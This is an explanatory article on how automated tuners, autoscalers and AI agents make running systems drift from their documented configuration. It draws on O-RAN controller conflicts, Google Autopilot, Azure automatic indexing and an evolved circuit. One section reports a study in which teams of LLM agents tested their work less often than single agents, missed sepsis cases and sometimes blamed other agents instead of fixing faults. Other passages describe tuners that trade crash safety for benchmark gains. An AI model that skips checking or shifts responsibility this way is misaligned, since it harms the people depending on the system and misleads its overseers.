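These differences may cause no visible harm until someone rebuilds the system. Suppose the files for the shop's checkout service declare 4 copies with 0.5 processor cores each, a total of 2.0 cores. Over several months, a tuner has moved the live service to 11 copies with 0.9 cores each, a total of 9.9. If the cluster fails and the team rebuilds it from the files, the service comes back with 2.0 cores, about 20 percent of its previous capacity.

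The result is different if the files leave out the number of copies or if someone has updated only one of the two settings:

| Contents of the files | What the rebuild starts | Total cores | Share of 9.9 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old number, old size | 4 copies at 0.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
| No number, old size | 1 copy at 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Old number, new size | 4 copies at 0.9 | 3.6 | 36% |
| New number, old size | 11 copies at 0.5 | 5.5 | 56% |

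Leaving the number of copies to the autoscaler is recommended, but it gives the smallest initial capacity. The autoscaler will add copies, and its declared minimum may raise the number quickly, but catching up with a heavy load takes time.

Suppose customers' requests need 5.9 cores and the autoscaler's target is 60 percent. If the service starts with 4 fully busy copies, the autoscaler's formula raises the number to 7, then 12, then 20. This takes at least three rounds at 15-second intervals, plus the time each new copy needs to start, and the service is overloaded for most of that time. It ends up with 20 copies at 0.5 cores each, or 10.0 cores in total, which is almost the same capacity as before the failure but in a different configuration.

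The 20 percent figure only compares the two capacities, so it does not prove that the rebuilt service would fail. The service might need no more than 2.0 cores at four in the morning, or the tuner might have given it more than it needed. The team can't tell from the files alone whether either is true, because the files contain neither the 9.9-core figure nor the load that led to it.

### Combinations that no controller chose

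So far one tuner has set both the number of copies and their size. Now suppose the autoscaler sets the number and a separate tuner sets the size to make the service respond faster. During a sale, customers' requests again need 5.9 cores. With 0.5 cores per copy, the autoscaler settles at 20 copies, each about 59 percent busy.

Requests then finish sooner when the tuner gives each copy 0.9 cores, so it keeps that value. The work hasn't changed, but the autoscaler measures use as a share of each copy's allotment, so its reading falls to about 33 percent. Its formula now gives 11 copies, and after five minutes it removes the other nine.

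The service now has 11 copies with 0.9 cores each, a combination that neither controller selected. The tuner measured the benefit of 0.9 cores while 20 copies were running, and the autoscaler reacted to a percentage without data on response times. An engineer who checks both settings will find a correct calculation behind the 11 copies and a good measurement behind the 0.9 cores, but nobody has tested the two together. Correcting only one setting can also do harm. If the engineer resets the size to 0.5 cores while 11 copies are running, the service will have 5.5 cores for work that needs 5.9.

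Researchers have studied such conflicts most closely in mobile networks. O-RAN (Open Radio Access Network) is a set of standards that lets a phone operator combine radio equipment and software from different companies. The operator can install control applications, called xApps, that adjust the network automatically. One xApp might save energy while another improves coverage, and they may come from companies that have never tested them together. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the standards, has published a specification on handling conflicts between xApps, according to *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025).

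O-RAN's standards distinguish three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same part of the network's behaviour. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* gives the example of one application that tilts an antenna and another that changes a threshold for moving phones between cells. Both changes shift the boundary at which a phone switches cells. In an implicit conflict, applications with separate goals interfere in a way that is hard to observe. The shop's two controllers resemble the applications in the antenna example, since each changes a different setting but both settings affect how busy the copies are.

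When two applications keep setting the same parameter, the latest command is always in force. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to predict the combined result from tests of each application alone, weighting each by how often it acts. If one sends a command every second and the other every four seconds, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the faster one always asks for 40 units of radio capacity and the slower one for 10, the average allocation is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 units, which neither application requested.

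The actual state depends on timing as well as on the values the applications choose. If both act equally often, the parameter swings back and forth. If one acts every tenth of a second and the other every five seconds, the faster one's setting is almost always in effect. Even when both act equally often, one application's setting can be in effect most of the time if its command regularly arrives just after the other's. The calculation assumes that neither application changes its decisions much in response to the other, so it would not work for the shop, where the autoscaler responds to the tuner's choice.

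*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) used real phones and radio transmissions to measure the effect on users. Two applications each sent a decision every ten seconds on how to divide a base station's capacity between a priority group of phones and an ordinary group. One always split the capacity equally, while the other gave the priority group a share that grew with the number of phones in it.

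With one phone in each group, both applications calculated a 50 percent share, so a test with only two phones would have found no conflict. After a minute, a third phone joined the priority group. One application now calculated 58 percent for that group while the other stayed at 50, and download speeds began to fluctuate. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the speeds averaged 2.96 megabits per second. In ten more runs, the controller rejected the equal-split application's commands whenever the two conflicted, and the average fell to 0.65.

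*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) studied controllers that work at different levels. One application divided a cell's capacity among three groups of phones, beginning with shares of 34, 33 and 33 percent. Three copies of another application each guaranteed 40 percent of the cell's capacity to one phone in a different group. Each phone's guarantee was larger than its whole group's share, and together the guarantees came to 120 percent. This impossible total arose only from the combination of applications, since the group-level application could never allocate more than 100 percent by itself and no single guarantee exceeded the cell's capacity.

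In a 17-minute run, their detector logged 147 cases of a guarantee exceeding a group's share, 49 of guarantees exceeding the whole cell, and 11 of repeated switching. The researchers had set up the conflict on purpose. A group's share could not exceed 39 percent, so a 40 percent guarantee was bound to conflict. The detector also counted an identical conflict at most once every 20 seconds. The counts show that these conflicts occur on real equipment and that a program can detect them, but they don't show how often the conflicts would occur in a commercial network.

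The experiment also showed a difference that comparing settings would not reveal. In one period, groups used more than their configured maximum 39 percent of the time. The correct maximum was set, but the base station's software treated it as a relative weight instead of a hard limit.

Some conflicts may do too little harm to need correcting. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) simulated two applications, one that improves coverage and one that saves energy, making opposing requests for transmission power. A method that could wait to see whether a problem persisted made 30 percent fewer unnecessary interventions.

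Researchers designed the conflicts in all the O-RAN experiments, but controllers also conflict in production. This happened in Red Hat's support case and in the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, which began when two copies of one automated program interfered with each other.

### Teams of LLM agents

An LLM agent could in principle notice a bad combination of settings, because it can read the whole configuration and test the result. Agents may be less likely to do so when they work in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with nine-agent teams, each with a project manager and eight programmers. Each programmer wrote one part of a program and could not message the others directly.

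In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other Anthropic models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

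The researchers then used another language model to read the agents' transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data or to discover that it was missing patients. Teams that discovered the problem were also less likely to try to fix it. Some agents said the fault was another agent's responsibility. Across all five models, these differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The researchers assigned the team structures but only observed the checking, so this figure does not prove that less checking caused the worse results.

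A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave weaker support. Teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points, but checking accounted for only 16 percent of the difference, which was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the first task but the smallest on this one, so a model's results on one task are a poor guide to how a team of its agents will behave on another.

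The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. On the sepsis task, teams with both the specification and the responsible agent scored 32 points higher than ordinary teams. The specification alone raised the score by 15 points but barely affected how often agents tested the program. So agents who have a document describing the whole system may still not check the system against it.

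These agents were writing new programs rather than running live infrastructure, and all of them used Anthropic's models. Still, their division of work resembles a service where one agent manages the number of copies, another their size, and a third the database. Each agent can complete its own task correctly while none checks the whole service.

### How often machines cause drift

No one appears to have published measurements of how often controllers, as opposed to people, make running systems differ from their files. Firefly's figure for weekly drift does not separate the two. Yang and colleagues tested their repair system on 372 cases of drift, but created those cases themselves. Dortort estimates that an agent could cause dozens of drift events per hour, compared with a handful per week from a person making manual changes, but gives no data.

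A controller's speed sets only an upper limit on how often it changes the system. An autoscaler that checks every 15 seconds could change the number of copies 5,760 times a day, but under a steady load it might not change it at all. An operator could get a better count by comparing the cloud provider's audit log with the declared files and noting which program made each change. Kubernetes' ownership records would help identify the programs, although they list only a field's current owners, not its earlier changes.

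Anyone who makes such a count must decide how to treat settings that the files leave out. If the shop's manifest says 4 copies, any other number the autoscaler chooses counts as drift. If an engineer deletes that line, the count falls to zero, even if the autoscaler keeps making the same changes.

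## What goes wrong when the tuner's goal leaves something out?

Many of a tuner's changes are harmless, but a few break a requirement in the documented design, and a count of changes doesn't distinguish between them. The design might require the database never to lose a confirmed order, or each site to be able to carry the full load if the other fails. A tuner's objective usually measures speed or cost. If breaking a requirement doesn't make that measurement worse, the tuner can break it and record an improvement.

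Copying the tuner's values into the configuration files removes the drift but doesn't solve this problem, because the documented configuration then violates the system's design.

### The forced write to disk

A database groups changes that belong together into a transaction. When a customer places an order, one transaction might record the order and reduce the stock. Before the database commits the transaction (confirms that it is permanent), it describes the changes in a log and forces the log onto the disk. Without the forced write, a power failure could erase the newest part of the log, which may still be in memory. After a crash, the database uses the log to restore committed changes that had not yet reached its main files.

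Forcing the log to disk is slow, and each transaction has to wait for it. MySQL's innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit setting controls how often this happens. At the default value of 1, MySQL forces the log to disk at every commit. At 2, it does so about once a second.

Suppose the online shop takes 50 orders a second during a sale. With the setting at 2, a power failure could erase about 50 orders that the shop has already confirmed to customers. A tuner that tries this value will measure only the faster transactions, because orders are lost only in a crash. If the machine loses power once a year, the chance of a power failure during a ten-minute trial is about 1 in 53,000. Over 150 such trials, it is about 1 in 350.

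Waiting for a crash would do little to help the tuner detect that a setting can lose data, because throughput counts every transaction the database completed, even those that later disappeared. The tuner might record the interrupted trial as a failure, but it would do the same if the power failed while the safe value was in use.

*External vs. Internal* (Pavlo, Butrovich and colleagues, 2019), an essay from the university group that created OtterTune, calls this the most common example the group found of a setting that can endanger data without stopping the database. The group writes that a tuner will use the faster value if it finds it, because only a person can decide what the organisation allows.

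The shop could try to estimate the loss in dollars. At $40 an order, 50 lost orders come to $2,000. If the power fails once a year and the faster setting saves $3,000 a year in hardware, the shop comes out $1,000 ahead by using the faster setting. But the $2,000 leaves out the anger of customers who paid and received nothing, and any legal duty to keep sales records. Somebody has to decide which consequences to count. A website that only logs page views might reasonably accept the risk of losing data.

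### Forbidden settings and permitted ranges

OtterTune's makers responded by taking some decisions away from the tuner. Van Aken (2021), in *How to prevent machine learning from wrecking your database*, divides settings into those that allocate resources, those that control how the database does a task, and those that give locations such as file paths and port numbers. OtterTune never changes locations. It may change most of the others, but its makers forbid any that could lose or corrupt data. Van Aken gives four examples:

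| Database | Setting | What it does | Risk of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit | Forces the log to disk at each commit | A crash can erase recent transactions |
| MySQL | innodb_doublewrite | Keeps a spare copy of a block of data while writing it | A crash during the write can leave no intact copy |
| PostgreSQL | fsync | Makes sure updates physically reach the disk | A crash can corrupt the database beyond repair |
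| PostgreSQL | full_page_writes | Periodically saves whole blocks in the log | A crash can corrupt data, possibly without anyone noticing |

OtterTune also gives each remaining setting a permitted range. It calculates the ranges for memory and similar resources from the machine's hardware, so the tuner doesn't allocate more than the machine has. It limits some timeouts to the range in which they are safe to tune. Users can change the list of settings and the ranges.

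A range based on hardware won't reflect requirements that exist only in a design document. On the shop's 32-gigabyte machine, the range might allow a 24-gigabyte cache, even though the original design capped the cache at 8 gigabytes to leave room for the nightly reporting job. If the tuner measures only daytime queries, that cap will have no effect unless someone enters it.

The list of forbidden settings could be much longer. In slides for a Microsoft research meeting, Pavlo (2018) proposed barring tuners from changing anything that needs a human value judgement, including hardware usage and recovery time. Recovery time is easy to overlook. A database regularly copies recent changes from memory into its main files, an operation called a checkpoint. Less frequent checkpoints reduce disk work, so a tuner may choose them. But the database then has more of its log to process after a crash, and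 customers wait longer for the service to return.

Not all newer tuners follow OtterTune's list. AgenticDB, the tuner based on a language model, has a validator that rejects settings known to be dangerous. But to explain how AgenticDB relieves a bottleneck in writing the log, Yang, Wang and colleagues use the example of changing innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit, the first setting in the table.

AgenticDB's largest gains over its best rival came on the two write-only workloads, 338 percent on MySQL and 202 percent on PostgreSQL. The score for both used only throughput and response time. Yang, Wang and colleagues do not report how much of the gain, if any, came from weaker protection against crashes. Anyone who copied the winning configuration to a live shop would need to know this, because losing data does harm there, unlike in a benchmark.

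### Spare capacity at Google

The manual describes the danger of skipping disk writes, but spare capacity is harder to judge because it looks like waste in the measurements, and it often is waste.

Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe the controller that sets processor and memory limits for programs on Google's internal cloud. Each program, or job, runs as a number of identical tasks. A task that exceeds its memory limit may be shut down, so engineers who set limits by hand usually ask for more than they need. Autopilot's main goal is to reduce this unused allowance, which the paper calls slack:

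slack = (limit − usage) ÷ limit

Average memory slack was 23 percent for jobs using Autopilot's machine-learning method. For manually configured jobs it was 46 or 60 percent, depending on how strictly Google enforced the limit. These were different jobs, so Autopilot may not explain the whole gap. A better comparison is of 500 jobs before and after they switched to Autopilot in the same month. Their average slack fell from 75 percent in the month before to 20 percent in the month after, and their unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162.

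Memory failures fell after the switch, even though the limits were tighter. The number of job-days with at least one task shut down for lack of memory dropped from 348 to 48 across the 500 jobs (a job-day is one job running for one day). Autopilot raises limits when usage grows, whereas people rarely revisit theirs. It also moved the jobs to a more lenient kind of limit, which Google enforces only when the whole machine runs short of memory, and this may explain some of the improvement.

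Much of the old headroom was therefore unnecessary for everyday fluctuations, but some of it may have been there in case a cluster failed. Large services run in several clusters so that if one fails, its traffic can move to the others. The spare capacity this requires goes unused on normal days.

Autopilot sets limits from past usage, and old measurements soon stop counting. In the simpler of its two methods, the weight of a measurement is

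weight = 2^(−age ÷ half-life)

The half-life is 48 hours for memory and 12 hours for processor use. If a cluster failed 30 days ago and its traffic moved elsewhere, the memory readings from that day now have a weight of 2^−15, or about 1/33,000. The processor readings have a weight of 2^−60. (The machine-learning method chooses how fast to discount old data for each job.)

Suppose the shop runs its checkout service at two sites. Each site uses 40 processor cores at its busiest and has a limit of 100, which leaves 60 percent slack. Autopilot adds a safety margin of 10 to 15 percent to its estimate of a job's needs, so it might set the limit at 46 cores and reduce the slack to 13 percent. If one site then fails, the other needs 80 cores. It may be able to borrow idle processors, and Autopilot will raise the limit as usage climbs. But every other service from the failed site will need extra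 capacity at the same time.

Google's engineers anticipated this and let a job's owner tell Autopilot to keep the job's limits high enough for it to take over immediately from a copy in another cluster. The limits therefore stay high enough if the owner knows about the requirement and selects the option. Rzadca and colleagues do not report how many owners did so, and their reliability figures cover memory failures, not the loss of a cluster.

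Headroom can also hide faults. One team's job began to run out of memory, and the team blamed Autopilot. They took weeks to find the real cause, a rare bug in their own program that wrote to the wrong part of memory. The earlier, higher memory limit had let the program run despite the bug.

Google has since looked for savings across whole machines. In *Take it to the Limit*, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) predicted the combined peak usage of all the tasks on a machine and let the tasks' limits add up to more than the machine's capacity. This raised usable processor capacity by 10 to 16 percent. Each change like this may be sound by itself, but a failover plan written earlier may depend on capacity that other jobs now use.

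### Trials on a few machines

Google tests a new version of Autopilot's method before giving it control of many jobs. Engineers first simulate it on recorded usage, then run it alongside the live system and log its recommendations without applying them. They examine the jobs it handles worst, which has exposed programming errors and unintended effects. Next, they let the new method set real limits for a small share of users in one cluster. If it does well, Google extends it one cluster at a time, waiting several hours between clusters, and can reverse the change if something looks wrong.

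The live test depends on spare capacity in other clusters. Rzadca and colleagues argue that even a complete failure in one cluster is unlikely to be catastrophic, because traffic will move to others that should have room for it. If Autopilot has removed too much headroom from those clusters, the test is less protected.

Engineers still introduce other kinds of automation in stages. *FastCI* (2026) describes a system that chooses which tests to run when engineers change the software used to train large language models. Its developers first tried it on a separate copy of the testing system, then let it handle only changes whose titles contained a keyword. Later they made it the default for eligible changes. Changing one configuration field sends new work back to the old process.

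A small trial can mislead if its machines are unrepresentative. *TUNA* (2025) reports that some PostgreSQL configurations that did best during tuning performed up to 76.1 percent worse on a new virtual machine. A trial can also be too short to reveal a problem. A cluster is unlikely to fail within a few days, so a limit that is too low for a failover will look like a success.

### Comparison and automatic rollback

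Microsoft's cloud database service, Azure SQL Database, can create and delete indexes automatically. An index is a sorted copy of part of a table that speeds up many searches by letting the database find rows without reading the whole table. It also takes up space and slows down writes, because the database has to update the index too. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) reports that the service significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases.

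The service predicts which indexes will help, but some predictions are wrong. Wu, Dutt and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* that about 11 percent of the indexes it created had to be removed because they made queries slower. They traced most of the serious errors to the database switching to an unsuitable method of combining two tables. The method takes each row of the first table and looks up its matches in the second, which works well for ten rows but badly for a million. When the database underestimates the number of rows, a new index makes this method look fast, so the database switches to it.

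In one experiment, Wu and colleagues created the recommended indexes for 724 queries, one query at a time. The total running time fell from 5.4 hours to 2.9, but 46 queries became significantly slower. This would be a clear success under an objective that used only the total, even if one of the 46 was the query customers wait for at checkout.

Azure therefore checks each change it makes. According to Microsoft's documentation for automatic tuning, the test lasts from 30 minutes to 72 hours, with more time for queries that run less often. If performance gets worse or doesn't improve noticeably, Azure reverses the change. Azure doesn't run this test when an engineer applies the same recommendation with a direct database command.

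Virtual-DBA, a consultancy, describes a case where the check worked. A new index had to be updated every time the customer loaded data in bulk, and the resources used by the affected queries more than doubled. Resource use across the whole database rose by only 3.9 percent, but Azure removed the index.

In Azure SQL Database, Microsoft still leaves automatic index creation and deletion off unless the customer turns them on, although creation is on by default in a newer product, SQL database in Fabric. The service also never deletes a unique index, which prevents two rows from having the same value, such as two customers with the same account number. A database may need such an index even if it doesn't make queries faster. Microsoft made this a fixed rule because performance data would not reveal that need.

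A less safe rule lets Azure, if deletion is on, remove an index that no query has used for 90 days, except on its more expensive service tiers. The shop may have an index that only the annual accounts use. If Azure removed it in April, nothing would get slower during the 72-hour check, and the accountants would discover the change in January. The shop could rebuild the index, so this would only be a nuisance.

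The same comparison wouldn't catch the problem with turning off the forced write to disk. Transactions would be faster afterward, so the change would pass. A comparison catches mistakes in the tuner's predictions, but it can't reveal a missing requirement if it uses the same measurements as the objective.

Rollback also cannot recover what the system lost before the setting was changed back. Returning the shop's database to the safe value after a power failure would not bring back the 50 lost orders.

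It is better to test a change before it goes live than to rely on reversing it afterwards. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) argues this from an experiment with robot software. The experiment compared testing each new version before deployment with a rollback rule that acted when performance fell more than 15 percent below its recent median. The rollback rule could react only after a bad version was in use. The choice of measurement also mattered, because a fault that was obvious in a detailed score could be invisible in the robot's success rate if that rate was zero both before and after the change.

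Rollback is still useful when something has visibly gone wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers dealt with 15.2 percent of incidents this way, including 6.3 percent by reversing a configuration change.

### Operator limits and a fallback controller

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google cooling system that must save energy within safety limits set by the operators. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. It then looks for the actions that would use the least energy without breaking any of the limits.

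The system discards actions if it has low confidence in its predictions about them. It checks the rest against the operators' limits and sends them to the data centre, where a separate local controller checks them against its own limits. If the system still breaks a safety limit, it automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also turn it off at any time, which returns the cooling to the conventional rules that ran it before.

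Over nine months, the gain in energy efficiency over the period before AI control grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent. Google kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system fell back to the old rules or whether the second check ever stopped a dangerous action. Their results show that substantial savings are possible under tight limits, but not how much each safeguard contributed.

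### Requirements that nobody listed

All these limits depend on people knowing in advance what to forbid. Google's cooling system surprised its operators by learning to take advantage of winter weather and produce colder water than normal. This saved energy, and the limits allowed it. They could also have allowed a harmful strategy that nobody had thought of.

When AgenticDB stopped PostgreSQL from restarting, it had reduced the detail in the database's log to a minimum while leaving on the processes that send the log to standby copies. Yang, Wang and colleagues mention this conflict as a known hazard in their introduction, but their validator did not catch it. The failed restart at least made the problem obvious. If AgenticDB had also turned off those processes, PostgreSQL would have started normally but could no longer have kept a standby copy up to date.

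Giving a language model written requirements helps but is not a reliable safeguard. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested this with code for updating a database. The data had six natural constraints, such as every person having a different ID. When the instructions didn't mention the constraints, the generated code checked none of them in any of 60 trials. When the instructions spelled out every constraint, the code still had no checks in 4 of 60 trials, and some of the other attempts were faulty. The paper concludes that the database itself should enforce such rules, whatever program is writing to it. The experiment did not involve tuning, but it suggests that a tuner with the design document in its instructions also needs a separate program that can reject its changes.

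Engineers can reduce the need for foresight by listing what a tuner may change instead of what it may not, as TuxBot's designers did. Leaving a harmless setting off an approved list loses some performance, but leaving a dangerous one off a forbidden list may lose data. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a production system that gradually changes the input data of machine-learning models. It may alter only inputs that engineers have designated, and fixed policies limit how far and how fast it changes them.

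Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that narrow lists of approved settings exclude some of the best configurations. Such lists are also not enough by themselves. Autopilot controls little more than the number of tasks and their processor and memory limits, which are all reasonable things to tune, but it could still remove the capacity for a failover by setting them too low.

It is better to start from the documented design and check, for each requirement, which of the tuner's measurements would get worse if the tuner broke it. If none would, the requirement needs its own limit. For the shop's two sites, the limit might be a minimum of 80 cores each, twice the normal peak. The tuner would keep reporting 50 percent slack, and the reason would be in the design document. This method can't find requirements that nobody wrote down.

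### Misleading measurements

A tuner can also go wrong when its measurement no longer indicates what its designers assumed. On 4 January 2021, the workplace messaging service Slack had an outage that began with overloaded network equipment. Slack's autoscaler used processor activity to decide how many web servers to run, and low activity normally meant low demand. Surfing Complexity's *Slack’s Jan 2021 outage* (2021) explains that processors were less busy during the outage because the servers were spending more time waiting for the network, and that this led the autoscaler to reduce the number of servers. Slack's own account confirms that the autoscaler removed servers during the incident.

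An attacker could cause a similar error on purpose. Anyone who can influence a tuner's measurements may be able to influence its settings without permission to change them. This could make the system slow, expensive or less secure, while the tuner's records would show a normal response to the data it received. Operators can reduce the risk by protecting measurements as carefully as they protect the configuration, and by comparing them with an independent source. Forbidden settings and fixed ranges still work when the measurements are false, but automatic rollback may not, because it often relies on the same data.

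## Why can people not explain some tuned settings?

A limit can keep a setting within a safe range, but it doesn't explain why a tuner chose a particular value in that range. An engineer who wants to move the database to a new machine, or make it cheaper to run, needs to know whether that value still matters.

Suppose the shop's tuner has raised the database cache to 20 gigabytes. If the files omit that number, the setting is unrecorded. If they include it but nobody knows why 20 works better than 12, the setting is unexplained. If nobody can tell how a 20-gigabyte cache will perform after the shop doubles its product catalogue, the setting's effect is unpredictable.

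These failures can occur separately. An engineer with enough measurements at different cache and catalogue sizes could predict the effect of a setting without being able to explain it. Another might understand that a larger cache saves reads from disk but not know whether 20 gigabytes will be enough for the next sale.

An engineer can use a tuner's log to fully explain why the tuner chose a setting and still not know why the database behaves as it does. In the earlier example of Bayesian optimisation, the log would show that a 24-gigabyte cache had the highest total score, but an engineer would learn nothing about caches from that.

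### Interactions between settings

A configuration is hard to explain partly because its settings affect one another. Suppose enlarging the cache adds 10 queries per second and allowing more connections adds 5. Together, the two changes would add 15 if their effects were independent. If they add only 8, the interaction is 8 − 10 − 5 = −7 queries per second, perhaps because the extra connections use memory that the database needs for other work.

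A system with n settings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact in this way. The number of possible groups of three grows even faster:

| Settings | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |
| 400 | 79,800 | 10,586,800 |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 287,280,400 |

The Société Générale researchers tuned at most 40 settings, but Oracle's database has more than 400. Liargkovas and colleagues report that Linux has over 1,200.

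A typical trial at the bank took about 30 minutes, including the time to restore the database. At that rate, testing every pair of settings once would take 16 days for 40 settings and four and a half years for 400. The results would apply to only one workload and one alternative value of each setting.

The practical difficulty is smaller than the table suggests, because most settings have little effect on any given workload. Van Aken and colleagues found that only three mattered much at the bank. The benefit of the most obvious one, a larger main cache, is easy to explain: the database can answer more queries without waiting for the disk.

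People can sometimes only guess why a tuned setting works. The best configurations for the bank's workload bypassed the operating system's cache for file reads and writes, while the best ones for a standard benchmark used it. Van Aken and colleagues suggested that the cache might handle the benchmark's many small writes more efficiently, but they did not test this. An engineer who found the setting in a file would therefore have only a plausible explanation for it.

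### The unexplained 5 percent

In one experiment at the bank, a configuration with ten tuned settings performed about 40 percent better than the bank's own. Van Aken and colleagues could not find any setting that explained a 5 percent advantage over an earlier result. (The comparison appears to be with the best configuration that the same method had found when it tuned ten settings chosen by an administrator.)

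The method was a form of random sampling and used no neural network or other learned model that could have hidden the reason. The researchers also had every value in the configuration, but they did not fully understand the database.

Changing the settings back one at a time and measuring the loss reveals the cause of an improvement if one setting is responsible. But if two settings help only in combination, undoing either one removes the whole gain, so each appears to be responsible for all of it. If either setting would be enough alone, undoing them one at a time shows no loss, so both appear useless.

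Testing every combination would avoid these errors but would take far too long. The two experiments each used a list of ten settings, and the lists had five in common, so the configurations could differ in as many as 15 settings. That gives 2^15, or 32,768, combinations. At 30 minutes each, the trials would take nearly two years.

The gain may also not have been real. Over six months, the speed of the same machine with the same configuration and workload varied by up to a factor of four, probably because it shared its storage with other systems. Repeated runs reduced this problem, but the researchers still thought that small differences were likely to be noise. The 5 percent figure also comes from comparing two experiments run at different times. It would be sensible to run the two configurations side by side to check that such a gain is real before spending weeks looking for its cause.

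### Thompson's evolved circuit

In a more extreme case from hardware, the effect was large and repeatable but its cause was obscure. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that artificial evolution designed on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

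The task was difficult because the circuit had no clock. One tone repeats every millisecond and the other every 0.1 milliseconds, but each of the chip's cells responds within a few billionths of a second. Many people thought that 100 such cells could not do the job without outside components.

Thompson described each candidate circuit with 1,800 bits, which set the function and connections of every cell in a 10-by-10 corner of the chip. The search began with 50 random strings of bits and repeated the following steps:

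1. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip and played five bursts of each tone.
2. It scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation.
4. It made the other 49 by selecting parents, with a preference for high scorers, often combining two of them, and changing a few bits at random.

After about 4,100 generations, or roughly two weeks, the circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

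Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. A program picked a cell, fixed its output at a constant value and measured the circuit's performance again. It released the cell if performance fell and otherwise left it fixed. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary.

Some of those 32 cells had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of them constant severely impaired the circuit, even though no other cell used the result of its function. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. An accurate diagram of the logic would leave out part of what made the circuit work.

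Small effects also made the important cells hard to find. Holding any one of several cells in a corner fixed made a difference too small to measure, but holding them all fixed did noticeable harm. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch occasional errors. An engineer who resets database settings one by one could miss a similar combined effect and discard a group of settings that matters as a whole.

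Later analysis explained much of the circuit. When the input goes high, the circuit's feedback loops settle into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second. The input stays high for 50 or 500 millionths of a second, depending on the tone, and the circuit shows no detectable activity for the rest of that time. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input falls, the output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted.

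Some physical trace of the pulse's length must therefore remain in the chip. One guess is that a tiny unintended store of electric charge slowly fills or empties, but the analysis did not confirm this. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

The circuit's sensitivity to its surroundings was easier to show. It worked over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the circuit into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. It also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

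So people knew every bit of the configuration, but could not fully explain it and could predict its behaviour only under conditions close to those of the tests. From the analysis, engineers could still predict that the circuit is unlikely to develop a strange fault after running normally for a long time, because every high input returns it to the same fixed state. They did not need to know how the circuit measured time to predict this.

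### Princeton's radio chips

In 2024, researchers led by Princeton University published a different method for designing parts for wireless chips, such as antennas and filters. The newsletter article *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes the method. The researchers represented each layout as a grid of black and white pixels, from 10 by 10 up to 25 by 25. Conventional simulation software calculated how thousands of example layouts would affect radio signals, and the researchers trained neural networks to predict those results from the images.

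The networks made it practical to search a huge number of layouts. A program generated 4,000 random designs, used a network to predict how each would behave, and kept those closest to the target. It then altered those designs at random to make another 4,000 and repeated the process. Designing a part 300 micrometres wide took about 6 minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

*AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) quotes the Princeton engineer Kaushik Sengupta describing an amplifier that looked like a QR code, with none of the usual symmetry. Prototypes still beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. A member of the research team said the designs went against the usual rules of thumb.

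Engineers can simulate any of these chip layouts to find out what it should do, because the equations that govern radio waves in metal are well known. The chips that the team manufactured performed much as the networks had predicted. But engineers lack a simpler explanation in terms of parts and purposes, such as "this strip blocks the unwanted frequency". Without one, an engineer who wants to change the frequency has no obvious place to start and may have to run the search again.

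Thompson's circuit poses a greater risk because its behaviour depended on effects the ordinary model of the chip ignored. Tuned software can fall into either category. If a good simulator exists, engineers can predict the effect of a strange configuration even if they can't explain it. A database that shares storage with unknown neighbours is closer to Thompson's chip, because its performance depends partly on things the engineers haven't modelled.

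### Did anyone understand hand-tuned systems?

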